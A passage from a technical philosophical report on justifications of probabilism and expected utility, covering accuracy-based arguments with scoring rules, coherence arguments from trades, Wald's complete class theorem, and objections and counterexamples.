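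A third reply is to accept that result. On this view, each refusal was permissible, and she may have acted on one of her probabilities at first and on another afterwards, as people do when they change their minds. This is hard to believe of someone who knew about both bets in advance and learned nothing new between them. The plan-based reply seems stronger, and Elga's case gives no reason to prefer precise credences over it unless separability has independent support. In his argument, as in the book for additivity, neither choice is wrong on its own, and only the two together are dominated.

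## Arguments from accuracy: probability without bets

Dutch books give people a practical reason to have credences that are probabilities. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) wanted a reason that concerns the beliefs themselves. He argued that a possible loss of money doesn't show that someone's credences represent the world badly. Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara had made much the same objection in 1979.

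Joyce proposed judging credences by how close they are to the truth. An ordinary belief is either right or wrong, but credences can be more or less accurate. If it rains, a credence of 0.9 in rain is closer to the truth than a credence of 0.6. The most accurate credences in any state are 1 in everything true and 0 in everything false. Joyce applies dominance to sets of credences as if they were options, so an agent should not have one set if another is closer to the truth in every state.

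### The Brier score

The best-known measure of distance from the truth is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The score is the sum, over all propositions, of the squared difference between the credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower scores are better.

The bettor of the previous section had credences of 0.6 in heads and 0.7 in tails, which cost her 30 cents when she used them as prices. Here are their Brier scores, next to those of a pair that adds up to 1:

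| Credences in heads and tails | Penalty if heads | Penalty if tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.16 + 0.49 = 0.65 | 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 |

The second pair is closer to the truth however the coin lands.

A diagram with the credence in heads on the horizontal axis and the credence in tails on the vertical axis shows why. If the coin lands heads, the truth is the corner (1, 0), and if it lands tails, the truth is the corner (0, 1). The line between these corners contains exactly the pairs that add up to 1, and (0.6, 0.7) lies above it. The perpendicular from that point meets the line at (0.45, 0.55), where each credence is lower by 0.15, half of the excess of 0.3. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.7) to either corner equals the squared distance from (0.45, 0.55) to that corner plus the squared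 length of the perpendicular. The squared length of the perpendicular is 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045, so the penalty falls by 0.045 in each state.

De Finetti and Savage had already used this geometry, but with money. In their game, a player receives a dollar for announcing a number for each of several propositions, and later pays back the average squared difference between her numbers and the truth values. If she announces 0.6 for a proposition and 0.2 for its negation, she pays back 10 cents if the proposition is true and 50 if it is false. If she announces 0.7 and 0.3, she pays back 9 or 49, which is a cent less either way. De Finetti and Savage could choose any scoring rule they liked, since a player who wants money will try to reduce whatever penalty they set. Joyce has to show that his score measures inaccuracy, because otherwise a believer has no reason to care about it.

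### The general theorem

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, whose final version appeared in 2009, proved that the result does not depend on the Brier score. Let s(1, x) be the penalty for having credence x in a true proposition, and s(0, x) the penalty for having it in a false one. Their theorem has three conditions:

- **Additivity.** The total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the separate credences.
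- **Continuity.** The penalty never jumps when a credence changes gradually.
- **Strict propriety.** For every p from 0 to 1, p·s(1, x) + (1−p)·s(0, x) is lowest at x = p and nowhere else.

Suppose the agent has credences between 0 and 1 in finitely many propositions. If these credences are not probabilities, some probabilities for the same propositions have a lower penalty in every state, whereas if they are probabilities, no other credences have an equal or lower penalty in every state. The argument needs both results, as the Dutch book argument needs both of its halves.

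Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, show that for a large class of strictly proper scores, forecasts avoid dominance exactly when they satisfy de Finetti's condition on prices. For these scores, the betting and accuracy arguments therefore support the same credences.

### What strict propriety does

The expression in the third condition is the expected penalty for having credence x, calculated with probability p. Strict propriety therefore means that anyone with probability p expects p to be the most accurate credence. Predd and colleagues illustrate this with p = 0.6. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.24 for a credence of 0.6 and 0.2425 for a credence of 0.65. If the penalty is instead the absolute difference between the credence and the truth value (1 or 0), the expected penalty is 0.48 for 0.6 and 0.47 for 0.65, and it keeps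 falling to 0.40 at a credence of 1. Under this score, anyone who is more than 50% confident would expect the lowest penalty from a credence of 1.

The argument for probabilities also fails with the absolute-distance score. In the coin case, the penalties for any pair of credences add up to 2 across the two states, so no pair dominates any other, and the argument can't rule out (0.6, 0.7). With three possibilities, incoherent credences can even dominate sensible ones. Fitelson, in *Round Table on Coherence (Part II)*, considers a fair three-sided die. Whichever side comes up, credences of 1/3 in each side have a total penalty of 4/3, while credences of 0 in all three have a penalty of only 1.

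The second half of the theorem follows almost immediately from strict propriety. If another set of credences did at least as well as a set of probabilities in every state, its expected penalty, calculated with those probabilities, would be no higher than theirs. This contradicts strict propriety, which requires the probabilities to have a lower expected penalty, calculated the same way, than any other set of credences.

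For the first half, let h(x) be the penalty that someone with credence x expects for that credence, which is x(1−x) under the Brier score. Strict propriety makes the graph of h curve downwards everywhere, with no straight stretches. The penalty for credence x is the height of the tangent at x, measured at 1 if the proposition is true and at 0 if it is false. At any other point y, the vertical gap between this tangent and the curve is a kind of distance from x to y, called a Bregman divergence. For the Brier score, this gap is (x−y)².

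De Finetti showed that a set of credences is a probability assignment exactly when it is a weighted average of the possible assignments of truth values, just as each point on the line is a weighted average of its two ends. Predd and colleagues prove that every other set of credences has a unique nearest point among these averages, as measured by the total divergence. Moving to that point lowers the penalty in every state by at least the divergence between the old credences and the new ones. In the coin case, this divergence is the 0.045 found with Pythagoras's theorem.

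The other two conditions, additivity and continuity, matter less than strict propriety. Additivity resembles the package principle, because it adds up separate penalties as the bookmaker adds up separate bets. The betting argument needs the package principle, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), Pettigrew and Michael Nielsen proved in 2022 that the accuracy theorem holds without additivity. Predd and colleagues left open whether it holds without continuity. Strict propriety requires a unique minimum. Without that uniqueness, even a score that gives every credence a penalty of 0 would qualify, and under that score no set of credences strictly dominates another.

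### Why measure accuracy this way?

Defending strict propriety by saying that every agent should expect her own credences to be the most accurate would be circular, because expected values make sense only for agents whose credences are already probabilities. Joyce raised this problem for an earlier argument by Roger Rosenkrantz. For example, someone with credence 1/3 in each of three exclusive and exhaustive propositions, and 3/4 in "the second or the third", has no single expected penalty, because the result depends on whether she treats the last two as one proposition.

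Joyce's original paper therefore used six other conditions, four of them fairly mild. Inaccuracy must vary continuously and grow without limit as credences move away from the truth values. It must depend only on credences and truth values. Moving one credence closer to the truth, with the others fixed, must reduce it. And it must be the same in two states if the credences are equally far from the truth in both.

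The condition about moving closer to the truth already excludes calibration, which compares credences with frequencies. Suppose two of four propositions are true. Someone with credence 1/2 in all four is perfectly calibrated, since half of them are true. Someone with credence 1 in both truths, and 1/10 and 0 in the two falsehoods, is slightly miscalibrated, although each of her credences is closer to the truth than the first person's.

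The remaining conditions concern compromises. If two sets of credences are equally inaccurate, Joyce requires the set halfway between them to be less inaccurate than either, and he forbids any bias towards one of the two. Maher objects in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* that two of the six conditions are implausible and that the argument fails without them.

The halfway condition does look stronger than Joyce's defence of it supports. He says it would be absurd if someone raised her credences and became less accurate, then raised them again by the same amounts and recovered her original accuracy. But if the coin lands heads, (0.6, 0.7), (0.45, 0.55) and the pair halfway between them all have an absolute distance of 1.1 from the truth. Absolute distance therefore violates Joyce's condition, which requires the halfway pair to be more accurate than the other two, without producing the case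 he calls absurd.

In 2009 Joyce argued directly for strict propriety. He claimed that for any set of probabilities, some evidence makes it the only rational set to have. If the score were not strictly proper, someone with one of these sets might expect another set to be at least as accurate, and could rationally switch to it even though her evidence forbids the switch. Hájek has criticised this argument and Pettigrew has defended it. The argument is not circular, because it assumes only that every set of probabilities is sometimes rational, not that degrees of belief that violate the probability axioms are always irrational. But it still relies on a rule about expected accuracy in addition to dominance.

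Statisticians usually favour strictly proper scores for a different reason, which is that forecasters who misreport their beliefs should expect a penalty (*Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*, 2026). In both that paper and the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), forecasts are probability distributions from the start, so this reason can't show that credences should be probabilities.

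*Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) calls it an open problem whether, when several numbers are forecast at once, every strictly proper score gives a better expected result to reports that are closer to the correct values. For a credence in a single proposition the answer is yes, because the gap between the tangent and the curve grows as the credence moves away from p.

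Even if we accept all strictly proper scores, they may disagree about which credences are better. Aaron Bronfman pointed out that an agent might find that one replacement dominates her credences on one score and another does so on a second score, but none does so on both. She could then reasonably keep her credences. In the coin case, the pair (0.45, 0.55) dominates (0.6, 0.7) on both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which penalises a credence of x by −ln x if the proposition is true and −ln(1−x) if it is false. The probabilities that dominate (0.6, 0.7) give heads between about 0.43 and 0.47 under the Brier score and between about 0.42 and 0.47 under the logarithmic score. The theorem does not guarantee such an overlap.

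Ben Levinstein worries instead that the importance of a proposition may depend on which state is true. For example, a particular person's well-being matters much more in states where you fall in love with them than in states where you never meet. He shows that a score whose weights vary in this way is no longer strictly proper, so the dominance argument fails.

### When the evidence excludes the better credences

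Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson argued in 2012 that dominance can conflict with evidence. In the kind of case they describe, an agent knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and her credences are 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Under the Brier score, every pair of credences that dominates hers has a credence in heads other than 0.7, because if she keeps 0.7 for heads, any change to her credence in tails makes her more accurate in one state and less accurate in the other. Every pair that dominates hers therefore conflicts with her evidence.

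The obvious repair, (0.7, 0.3), does not dominate (0.7, 0.6). Its penalty is lower if the coin lands heads (0.18 against 0.45) but higher if it lands tails (0.98 against 0.65).

Joyce can't simply reply that accuracy takes priority over evidence. Fitelson notes that Joyce rejects absolute distance as a measure of inaccuracy because, under it, credences of 1/3 in each side of a fair three-sided die are dominated, even though the evidence supports them. If evidence outweighs dominance in that case, it might do so here too.

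One reply restricts the dominance argument to the credences an agent starts with, before any evidence can exclude the better ones. If her initial credences are probabilities and she updates by conditionalization, she never reaches (0.7, 0.6). But the usual accuracy argument for conditionalization is that it minimises expected inaccuracy, so this reply also relies on more than dominance.

Another reply builds the evidence into the comparison. Pettigrew's *Accuracy and Evidence* (2013) considers several ways to do this, including treating the evidence as a constraint on which credences are available. A later version compares expected penalties under every assignment of chances that the evidence allows. Here the evidence allows only one assignment, under which (0.7, 0.6) has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.51, and (0.7, 0.3) has 0.42. The pair that fits the evidence now also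 has the lower expected penalty. But its penalty is lower on average, not in every state, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that the argument still needs to explain why agents should defer to chances in this way. Meacham doubts that accuracy alone can justify the rules about evidence.

### Infinitely many propositions and other limits

The theorem covers only finitely many propositions, and with infinitely many the total penalty may be infinite. Suppose someone has credences of 0.6 in heads and 0.7 in tails for every toss in an endless series. Switching to 0.45 and 0.55 lowers the penalty by 0.045 on each toss, but the total is infinite before and after the switch, so comparing totals shows no improvement.

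Sean Walsh extended the Brier score to countably many propositions and showed that probabilities, and only probabilities, avoid dominance under the extended score. Mikayla Kelley, in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020), generalised this result to a wider range of scores.

A simpler approach compares penalties only where two sets of credences differ. Any violation of the three axioms involves only a few propositions, so the finite theorem supplies better credences in those, and the agent can keep the rest unchanged. But the new credences may clash with others she has, and then a further set will dominate the result. This matters because being dominated isn't always a fault. If someone may name any whole number of dollars to receive, each choice is dominated by a larger number, yet not every choice can be irrational. Defenders of the accuracy argument therefore usually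 condemn a set of credences only if some set that dominates it is itself undominated.

The theorem also compares only credences in the same propositions. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation has a Brier penalty of 0.5, while someone with a credence of 0.5 in the claim and no opinion about the negation has a penalty of 0.25. Adding penalties therefore favors having fewer opinions. Averaging them doesn't solve the problem, because the best plan is then to have an opinion only about a tautology.

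As with other options, dominance among credences is a good guide only if having those credences doesn't affect which state is true. Suppose a mind reader will make a claim true if your credences are 0.8 in it and 0.1 in its negation. If you have any other pair of credences, he will make the claim false if your credence in it is above 0.5, and true if it is 0.5 or below. The pair (0.8, 0.1) gets a penalty of 0.05, while every other pair gets at least 0.25. Joyce and Pettigrew accept that the argument doesn't apply in such cases. Jason Konek and Levinstein reply that different principles govern beliefs and actions, so dominance still applies to beliefs.

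### From belief to choice

Even where the argument succeeds, it constrains only what the agent believes, and it doesn't determine which probabilities she should have. For example, a credence of 0.99 that a fair coin will land heads is undominated if her credence in tails is 0.01. An agent with coherent credences can also still choose the option with the best worst case, or pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 only if an event she considers 45% likely occurs.

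Conversely, someone can bet sensibly without having credences that are probabilities. Pruss describes a person who has certain incoherent credences but escapes every Dutch book by using a non-standard way of averaging to make decisions. A ban on inaccurate credences would still apply to this person, but would give them no reason to bet differently. Deriving expected utility requires a further premise connecting credences to preferences among options.

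## Arguments from trades and whole plans: consistent prices and priors

The arguments from bets and accuracy concern what an agent believes, and leave open how she should act on those beliefs. Another group of arguments starts from her actions, treating everything she does or plans to do as one large option. If no rearrangement of that option would have served her better, her choices fit some fixed set of weights. These weights are prices when she is choosing among goods and probabilities when she is choosing under uncertainty.

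### Prices from trades

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky describes Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange and makes three trades.

| | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 1 |
| Gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| Gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| Gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

She has lost 3 apples and gained nothing, so making no trades dominates what she did. No exchange rate fits all three trades. The first makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples, but the second only if it is worth at most 2, and the third only if at most 3.

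Yudkowsky claims, without a proof, that waste and inconsistent rates always go together in this way. To make the claim precise, write each trade as a list of changes, so that Alice's first trade is (−8, +2). Then exactly one of the following is true:

- At some set of positive prices, every trade is worth at least 0 to her.
- Some combination of the trades, with each one repeated or scaled down as needed, leaves her with less of some good and no more of any.

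They can't both be true, because trades each worth at least 0 at positive prices can't add up to a pure loss. One of them must be true, because if no combination of her trades is a pure loss, such prices exist. The combinations form a convex set, meaning one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A flat surface therefore separates this set from the pure losses, and the direction perpendicular to that surface gives the prices.

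The argument depends on being able to scale trades down. Suppose Alice stops after her second trade, with 2 apples and 2 oranges. No single rate fits those two trades, but if she had to take or leave each trade whole, she hasn't wasted anything, because she could only have ended with (8,1), (0,3), (2,2) or (10,0), and none of these dominates another. If she could have made half of the first trade, she would have had 4 apples and 2 oranges, which dominates (2,2).

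Her preferences may also be sensible. Perhaps her first two apples are worth 1.2 oranges together, and the next six add only 0.5. Each trade then raises the value of her fruit, from 2.7 oranges to 3 and then to 3.2. She has a consistent utility function, but apples have no constant price for her. In general, the prices describe small changes around the point where she ends up, and they may not hold for large ones.

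The argument also assumes that she wants more of every good. If Alice dislikes plums, ending up with fewer of them isn't a loss.

### The hospital budget

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to Robert, a hospital administrator with a budget of $100 million. Robert wants to save as many lives as possible and does not care about money for its own sake. Three of his options are:

| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
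|---|---|---|---|
| Training nurses in hygiene | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |
| A dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | about $33,000 |
| A liver transplant | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

If he pays for the transplant and not the machine, he could switch and save two more lives with $900,000 left over. If no such switch would help, his choices fit some price per life, even if he has no figure in mind. He funds options that cost less than that price per life and rejects those that cost more. If he accepts every option below $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, and no options fall in between, any price in that range fits.

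Large projects can break this pattern. One that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million costs only $2,000 per life, but he can't afford it. With $4 million left, he may have to fund a project that saves 8 lives for $4 million, even though another would save 15 for $5 million.

If Robert also thinks that saving a child matters more than saving an old person, he faces the same problem as Alice. Suppose he gives up saving 8 old people to save 2 children in one part of the budget, and gives up saving 1 child to save 2 old people in another. If he could make the second swap twice, he would save the same number of children and 4 fewer old people than if he had made no swaps. To avoid this, he needs to use a consistent rate between the two groups, but the argument doesn't determine what that rate should be.

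Robert's price per life also depends on his budget. If he had twice as much money, he would fund more expensive projects, so the price that fits his choices would rise even though his values had not changed.

### From goods to states

The same method works for uncertainty if we treat the payoff in each state as a separate good. An option that pays 10 in one state and 1 in another is like a basket with 10 apples and 1 orange, and the relative prices of the goods become the probabilities of the states.

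Prices among ordinary goods are enough to decide whether to take some gambles. If Alice values an orange at 2 apples and a plum at half an apple, she should give up an apple for a gamble that pays an orange on heads and 3 plums on tails. She gets the equivalent of 2 apples on heads and 1.5 on tails, so refusing is dominated. For gambles that might leave her worse off, Yudkowsky refers readers to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he calls the real argument and says he can't reduce to a simple demonstration. *Complete Class* (Demski 2018) explains the theorem with a diagram.

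In Wald's framework, the agent makes an observation and then acts. The probability of each observation x depends on the state s. A plan d assigns an action d(x) to each observation, and a mixed plan leaves some of these choices to chance, such as a coin toss. Writing L(s, a) for the loss from action a in state s, the risk of a plan in a state is its average loss there:

R(s, d) = Σₓ P(x given s) · L(s, d(x)).

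One plan dominates another here if its risk is at least as low in every state and lower in some. A plan is admissible if no other available plan dominates it. A prior π assigns a probability to each state before the observation, and a plan d is Bayes-optimal for π if it minimises the average risk across states, Σₛ π(s)·R(s, d). A class of plans is complete if every plan outside it is dominated by some plan in it, and the complete class theorem is named after this property.

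The traveller choosing between the bus and walking is an example, with utilities in place of losses. Suppose she hears a traffic report that is right 80% of the time, whether traffic is light or heavy. She can take the bus if the report says "light" and walk if it says "heavy", or do the opposite.

| Plan | Heavy traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the bus | −2 | 1 |
| Always walk | −1 | −1 |
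| Follow the report | −1.2 | 0.6 |
| Do the opposite | −1.8 | −0.6 |

Following the report dominates doing the opposite, although neither taking the bus nor walking dominates the other. Following the report is Bayes-optimal if her prior probability of heavy traffic is between 1/3 and 8/9. For these priors, conditionalizing on a report of heavy traffic raises the probability to at least 2/3, the threshold for walking, and conditionalizing on a report of light traffic lowers it to 2/3 or less.

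A plan's average risk is a sum with a separate term for each observation, so a plan that minimises the total also minimises each term. Minimising a term means choosing the action with the highest expected utility after conditionalizing on that observation. An argument that plans should be Bayes-optimal is therefore also an argument for planning to conditionalize.

### The separating-hyperplane proof

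For finitely many states, observations and actions, the theorem is that a plan is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for some prior that gives every state positive probability. The "if" half holds because any plan that dominated the Bayes-optimal one would have higher expected utility under that prior.

The other half depends on mixed plans. Among the options (2,2), (1,10) and (10,1) from the beginning of this report, (2,2) is undominated but is not the best for any prior. A mixed plan that chooses between the other two by a fair coin toss averages 5.5 in each state, so it dominates (2,2). Any mix that gives (1,10) a chance between 1/9 and 8/9 also dominates it. Tossing a coin, like dividing Alice's first trade in half, makes points between two extreme options available.

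For the general proof, plot each plan as a point whose coordinates are its average payoffs in the different states. Because the agent can mix plans, the available points form a convex set. Let v be the point of an admissible plan. The points that are better than v in every state form another convex set, and no available point belongs to it. The separating hyperplane theorem guarantees a flat boundary between any two convex sets that don't overlap (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). There are therefore weights w₁, …, wₙ, not all 0, and a constant c such that

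w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≤ c for every available point x, and

w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ ≥ c for every point y that is better than v in every state.

No weight can be negative. If one were, we could raise y in that state until the second sum fell below c. The weighted sum of v is exactly c, because v is available and points better than v in every state lie arbitrarily close to it. No available plan has a higher sum, so v is Bayes-optimal for the prior we get by dividing the weights by their total.

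In the example, the admissible plans lie on the line from (1,10) to (10,1), where the two payoffs add up to 11. Both payoffs have equal weight in this sum, so every plan on the line fits a prior of 1/2 for each state. The corner plan (1,10) also fits any prior that gives the first state less than 1/2.

Dividing by the total is only a convention, because doubling every weight leaves the comparisons between plans unchanged. Yudkowsky argues separately that the weights must add up to 1, but his argument assumes that people value an apple they already have at 1, whatever their weights. Under that assumption, someone with weights of 0.6 for heads and 0.7 for tails would trade her apple for a gamble that gives her 0.8 apples either way, since 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04. If she applied the same weights to the apple she has, she would value it at 1.3 and keep it.

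### When every state has positive probability

The proof so far allows some weights to be 0, a gap that a reader found in the original version of Demski's post. Suppose an agent announces a credence x that a coin will land heads and receives the Brier penalty, which is (1−x)² for heads and x² for tails. Announcing 0 is admissible, because every other announcement is penalized if the coin lands tails. But it is Bayes-optimal only for a prior that gives heads probability 0.

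The problem arises because there are infinitely many actions, which give the set of available points a curved edge. If the agent announces 0.01 instead of 0, her penalty rises by 0.0001 on tails and falls by 0.0199 on heads, which is 199 times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the announcement approaches 0. So if heads has any positive probability, some announcement above 0 has a lower expected penalty than announcing 0.

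Suppose there are finitely many states and plans can be mixed. Then an admissible plan maximizes expected utility under some prior that gives every state positive probability exactly when there is a positive number M such that any other plan that gains in one state loses at least 1/M as much in another.

The limit always exists when there are finitely many actions and observations. Demski suspected that the theorem held in this case but did not know how to prove it. The result about trades proves it. Each switch from the admissible plan v to a plan without randomisation can be treated as a trade, with payoffs in different states as the goods. If no positive weights make every switch worth 0 or less, some combination of switches gains in at least one state and loses in none. When scaled down enough, that combination gives a mixed plan that dominates v, which is impossible because v is admissible.

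With infinitely many states, the theorem no longer holds in this form. If there is a state for every real number, no prior can give each of them positive probability, so even an admissible plan can't fit such a prior. If there is a state for every positive whole number, a prior that treats them all alike has to give each one probability 0, and so can only be finitely additive. Under that prior, improving any option by 1/n in state n makes it better in every state but leaves its expected utility the same. This is because the gain exceeds any given positive amount in only finitely many states, which together have probability 0, so the expected gain is 0. An agent who maximises expected utility can therefore choose the original option, even though it is dominated. *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) finds ties of this kind in Savage's theory.

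### Why Demski prefers this to a bookmaker

Demski argues that Wald's theorem is a better foundation for decision theory than Dutch book or money pump arguments. Those arguments constrain an agent's actual decisions by what would happen in imaginary games about money. He thinks an agent who cares only about consequences has no reason to accept such constraints. The arguments also equate belief with willingness to bet and preference with willingness to pay, whereas a theory of choice should connect beliefs to all kinds of actions.

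Wald's argument applies to the decision the agent actually faces. Its advantage over the bookmaker argument is that it can be used to offer the agent a better plan, whereas a bookmaker exposes her incoherence by exploiting it. An agent about to choose (2,2) can instead toss a coin between the other two options, and she can see why this is better without fearing a clever opponent. Wald's argument also treats dominance as a rule about whole plans rather than dispositions, so it avoids the objection that the harmful situation may never arise.

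### Removing the assumed numbers

The argument can't serve as a foundation for probability if it assumes probabilities, and Wald's framework does. It takes as given the probabilities of the observations in each state and the chances of the coin's outcomes. It also assumes that losses are numbers that can be averaged. Demski sketches a way to remove each of these assumptions.

We can first remove the probabilities of observations by including the report in the description of the state. If a report is right 80% of the time, for example, heavy traffic with a correct report is one state, and heavy traffic with an incorrect report is another. Each state then determines the observation, so the probability of any observation given the state is 0 or 1, which is a special case of the original theorem.

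The price of this step is that dominance rules out much less. In the traveller's case there are now four states:

| Plan | Heavy, report "heavy" | Heavy, report "light" | Light, report "heavy" | Light, report "light" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the report | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Do the opposite | −2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Doing the opposite was dominated before, but now it does better in the two states where the report is wrong. It is even Bayes-optimal under a prior on which the report is usually wrong. If the states are detailed enough, almost any plan will do better than its rivals in some state and will therefore be admissible.

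To replace the numerical losses, Demski first assumes only that the agent has a preference ordering in each state, and derives utilities from it with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. He then tries to weaken that theorem's axioms. For independence, he includes the results of coin tosses in the states, so that a mixed plan becomes an ordinary plan that depends on the coin. He no longer has to assume the chances, because coins represent them. He claims that anyone who violates independence then has a dominating plan available. For continuity, he relies on a theorem by Marcus Pivato that yields utilities without that axiom, though some may be infinite.

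He describes this as a brief sketch, and the step about coins looks the weakest. When the coin is part of the state, the mixed plan no longer dominates (2,2):

| | First state, heads | First state, tails | Second state, heads | Second state, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,10) on heads, (10,1) on tails | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| (2,2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The mixed plan is worse in two of the four states. To recover the earlier result, we need a reason to average across heads and tails. Pivato's theorem concerns separable preferences. Here, separability means that an agent's ranking of results if the coin lands heads does not depend on what she would have received if it had landed tails. People who violate independence in Allais's cases may reject separability.

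*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) likewise objects that Wald's theorem assumes a utility function, and uses a hyperplane differently. In its setup, a leader chooses a successor, who will then face one of several lists of lotteries. The leader's own choices must depend only on the lotteries available. She must also choose a successor who would bring about the same results as she would, if one is available.

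Suppose shifting some probability between outcomes could change her choice from one list, and the opposite shift could change her choice from another. The post then constructs two situations in which she faces the same list of lotteries but has to choose different ones to get a matching successor. This is impossible if the lotteries alone determine her choice. So the possible changes to her choices never point in opposite directions, and a hyperplane separates them from their opposites. The direction perpendicular to the hyperplane gives the utilities. This argument doesn't assume a utility function, but it takes the probabilities in the lotteries as given. Its main premise, that she should want a successor like herself, also isn't a form of dominance.

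### What the averages assume

Wald's theorem assumes that an agent should value a coin toss by its average in each state, and the theorem's conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose the numbers in (2,2), (1,10) and (10,1) are thousands of dollars, and the agent is so cautious that her utilities for $1,000, $2,000 and $10,000 are 0, 9 and 10. A coin toss between (1,10) and (10,1) then has an average utility of 5 in each state, while (2,2) has a utility of 9 in each. So (2,2) is her best option, and it maximizes expected utility under an even prior.

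This is a sound reply to someone who reads the numbers as money. Wald's theorem needs utilities, and utilities of the usual kind already reflect the agent's attitude to known chances. The theorem extends expected utility from known chances, such as coin tosses, to cases where the chances aren't known. An agent who maximises expected utility when she knows the chances, and who refuses dominated plans, must choose as if she also had probabilities for the states. That is a substantial result, but it doesn't show why someone should maximise expected utility in the first place.

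The theorem also requires complete preferences. EJT (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that the theorem therefore does not show that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated plans. If the agent has no ranking for some pairs of results, we can't assign a single number to each result, so we can't plot a point or draw a hyperplane.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose Alice has no preference between an apple and an orange, and adding a strawberry to the apple doesn't create one. She can choose among these options:

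| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | apple | orange |
| Option B | orange | orange |
| Option C | apple | apple and strawberry |

Neither B nor C dominates A, because each differs from A in only one state, where Alice has no preference between the results. But no utility function makes A best if both states have positive probability. For A to be at least as good as B, an apple must have at least as much utility as an orange. For A to be at least as good as C, an orange must have at least as much utility as an apple with a strawberry. An apple alone would then have at least as much utility as an apple with a strawberry, but Alice prefers the apple with the strawberry. A later section discusses the separate dispute over whether an agent may have preferences like these.

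### Whether one prior must fit every decision

Even when all its premises hold, the theorem provides a prior for only one plan. That prior may not fit the agent's other decisions or match her beliefs. For example, the priors that fit a choice of (10,1) give the first state a probability of at least 1/2, even if the agent is almost certain of the second state. Like Robert's price per life, these priors depend on the alternatives as well as on her attitudes.

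Demski points out that the proof never assumes the agent is uncertain about the states. If we replace states with people, and payoffs in a state with a person's utility, the same proof shows that a group decision maximises some weighted sum of its members' utilities if no alternative would benefit someone without harming anyone else. He connects this result with John Harsanyi's theorem about utilitarianism. In this version, the weights represent each person's influence rather than beliefs. One of his readers objected that the weights may only rationalise a decision after the fact, since two people can reach such an agreement by bargaining, without choosing weights and maximising the weighted sum. Demski largely accepted this and agreed that it also counts against the Bayesian reading.

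The economist Manski (2008) would stop here. In *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, he defends a much weaker theory. His example is a farmer who must choose between planting corn, planting soy and leaving a field fallow, without knowing the costs, harvest or prices. The farmer wants a high profit from this choice, and has no reason to care whether it is consistent with what he would have done if offered other crops. Manski therefore considers any choice rational if it respects weak dominance and, where probabilities are known, stochastic dominance, which makes expected utility one acceptable rule among several.

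But an agent's choices in several decisions she actually faces can be dominated when taken together, even if none is dominated on its own. Suppose a cautious agent always maximises her lowest average payoff across the states. She chooses between (1,10) and (10,1), and also between (4,0) and (0,1). Both decisions involve the same two states, and she may mix the options in each.

| | First decision | Second decision | Total |
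|---|---|---|---|
| Her choices | (5.5, 5.5) | (0.8, 0.8) | (6.3, 6.3) |
| A better plan | (3.5, 7.5) | (4, 0) | (7.5, 7.5) |

Her first choice is an even mix, which fits only a prior of 1/2 for the first state. Her second choice gives (4,0) a 1/5 chance, which fits only a prior of 1/5. Each choice is admissible by itself, but together they are worse than a plan that gives (1,10) a 13/18 chance in the first decision and takes (4,0) in the second. As in Alice's case, this happens because she trades payoffs between the same two states at one to one in one decision and four to one in the other.

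So a single prior has to fit all the decisions that belong to one plan, if their payoffs add up in each state. The condition that payoffs add up is related to the package principle. Manski could accept this conclusion, because he counts future choices as relevant when the agent's welfare depends on the whole sequence. He rejects only the demand for consistency with choices the agent will never face. The cautious agent can also keep her rule if she applies it once to the total, and she would then find (7.5, 7.5) herself.

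This gives Wald's argument more force for someone who will face many decisions than for someone who will face one, because each new decision can narrow the range of priors that fit them all. We can require the same prior to fit choices she never faces only if we apply dominance to her dispositions, which is the reading Demski hoped to avoid.

### A counterexample to the general claim

*Let's look for coherence theorems* (2023) tries to state the general claim precisely and argues that it is false. The post considers one-player games in which a hidden state determines everything the player doesn't know. On each turn, she may receive some information about this state before acting. Her actions and the hidden state together determine an outcome. Her preferences over outcomes are transitive, but she may be unable to compare some outcomes. The claim is that every strategy is either dominated or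 maximises expected utility for some probabilities and some utilities that respect her preferences.

In the counterexample, the hidden state is a whole number. The player may pass, which leaves her where she was, or play, choosing her own whole number by counting up one turn at a time until she stops. She loses if her number matches the hidden one and wins otherwise. She prefers winning to passing and passing to losing.

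Passing is not dominated, because every number she might choose loses in one state. Yet it never maximises expected utility. Give passing a utility of 0, winning w and losing −l, with w and l both positive. Under any probability distribution over the whole numbers, some number n has a probability below w/(w + l). Choosing that number has an expected utility of

(1 − P(n))·w − P(n)·l = w − P(n)·(w + l) > 0,

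so it is better than passing, even if the prize is a biscuit and losing means death.

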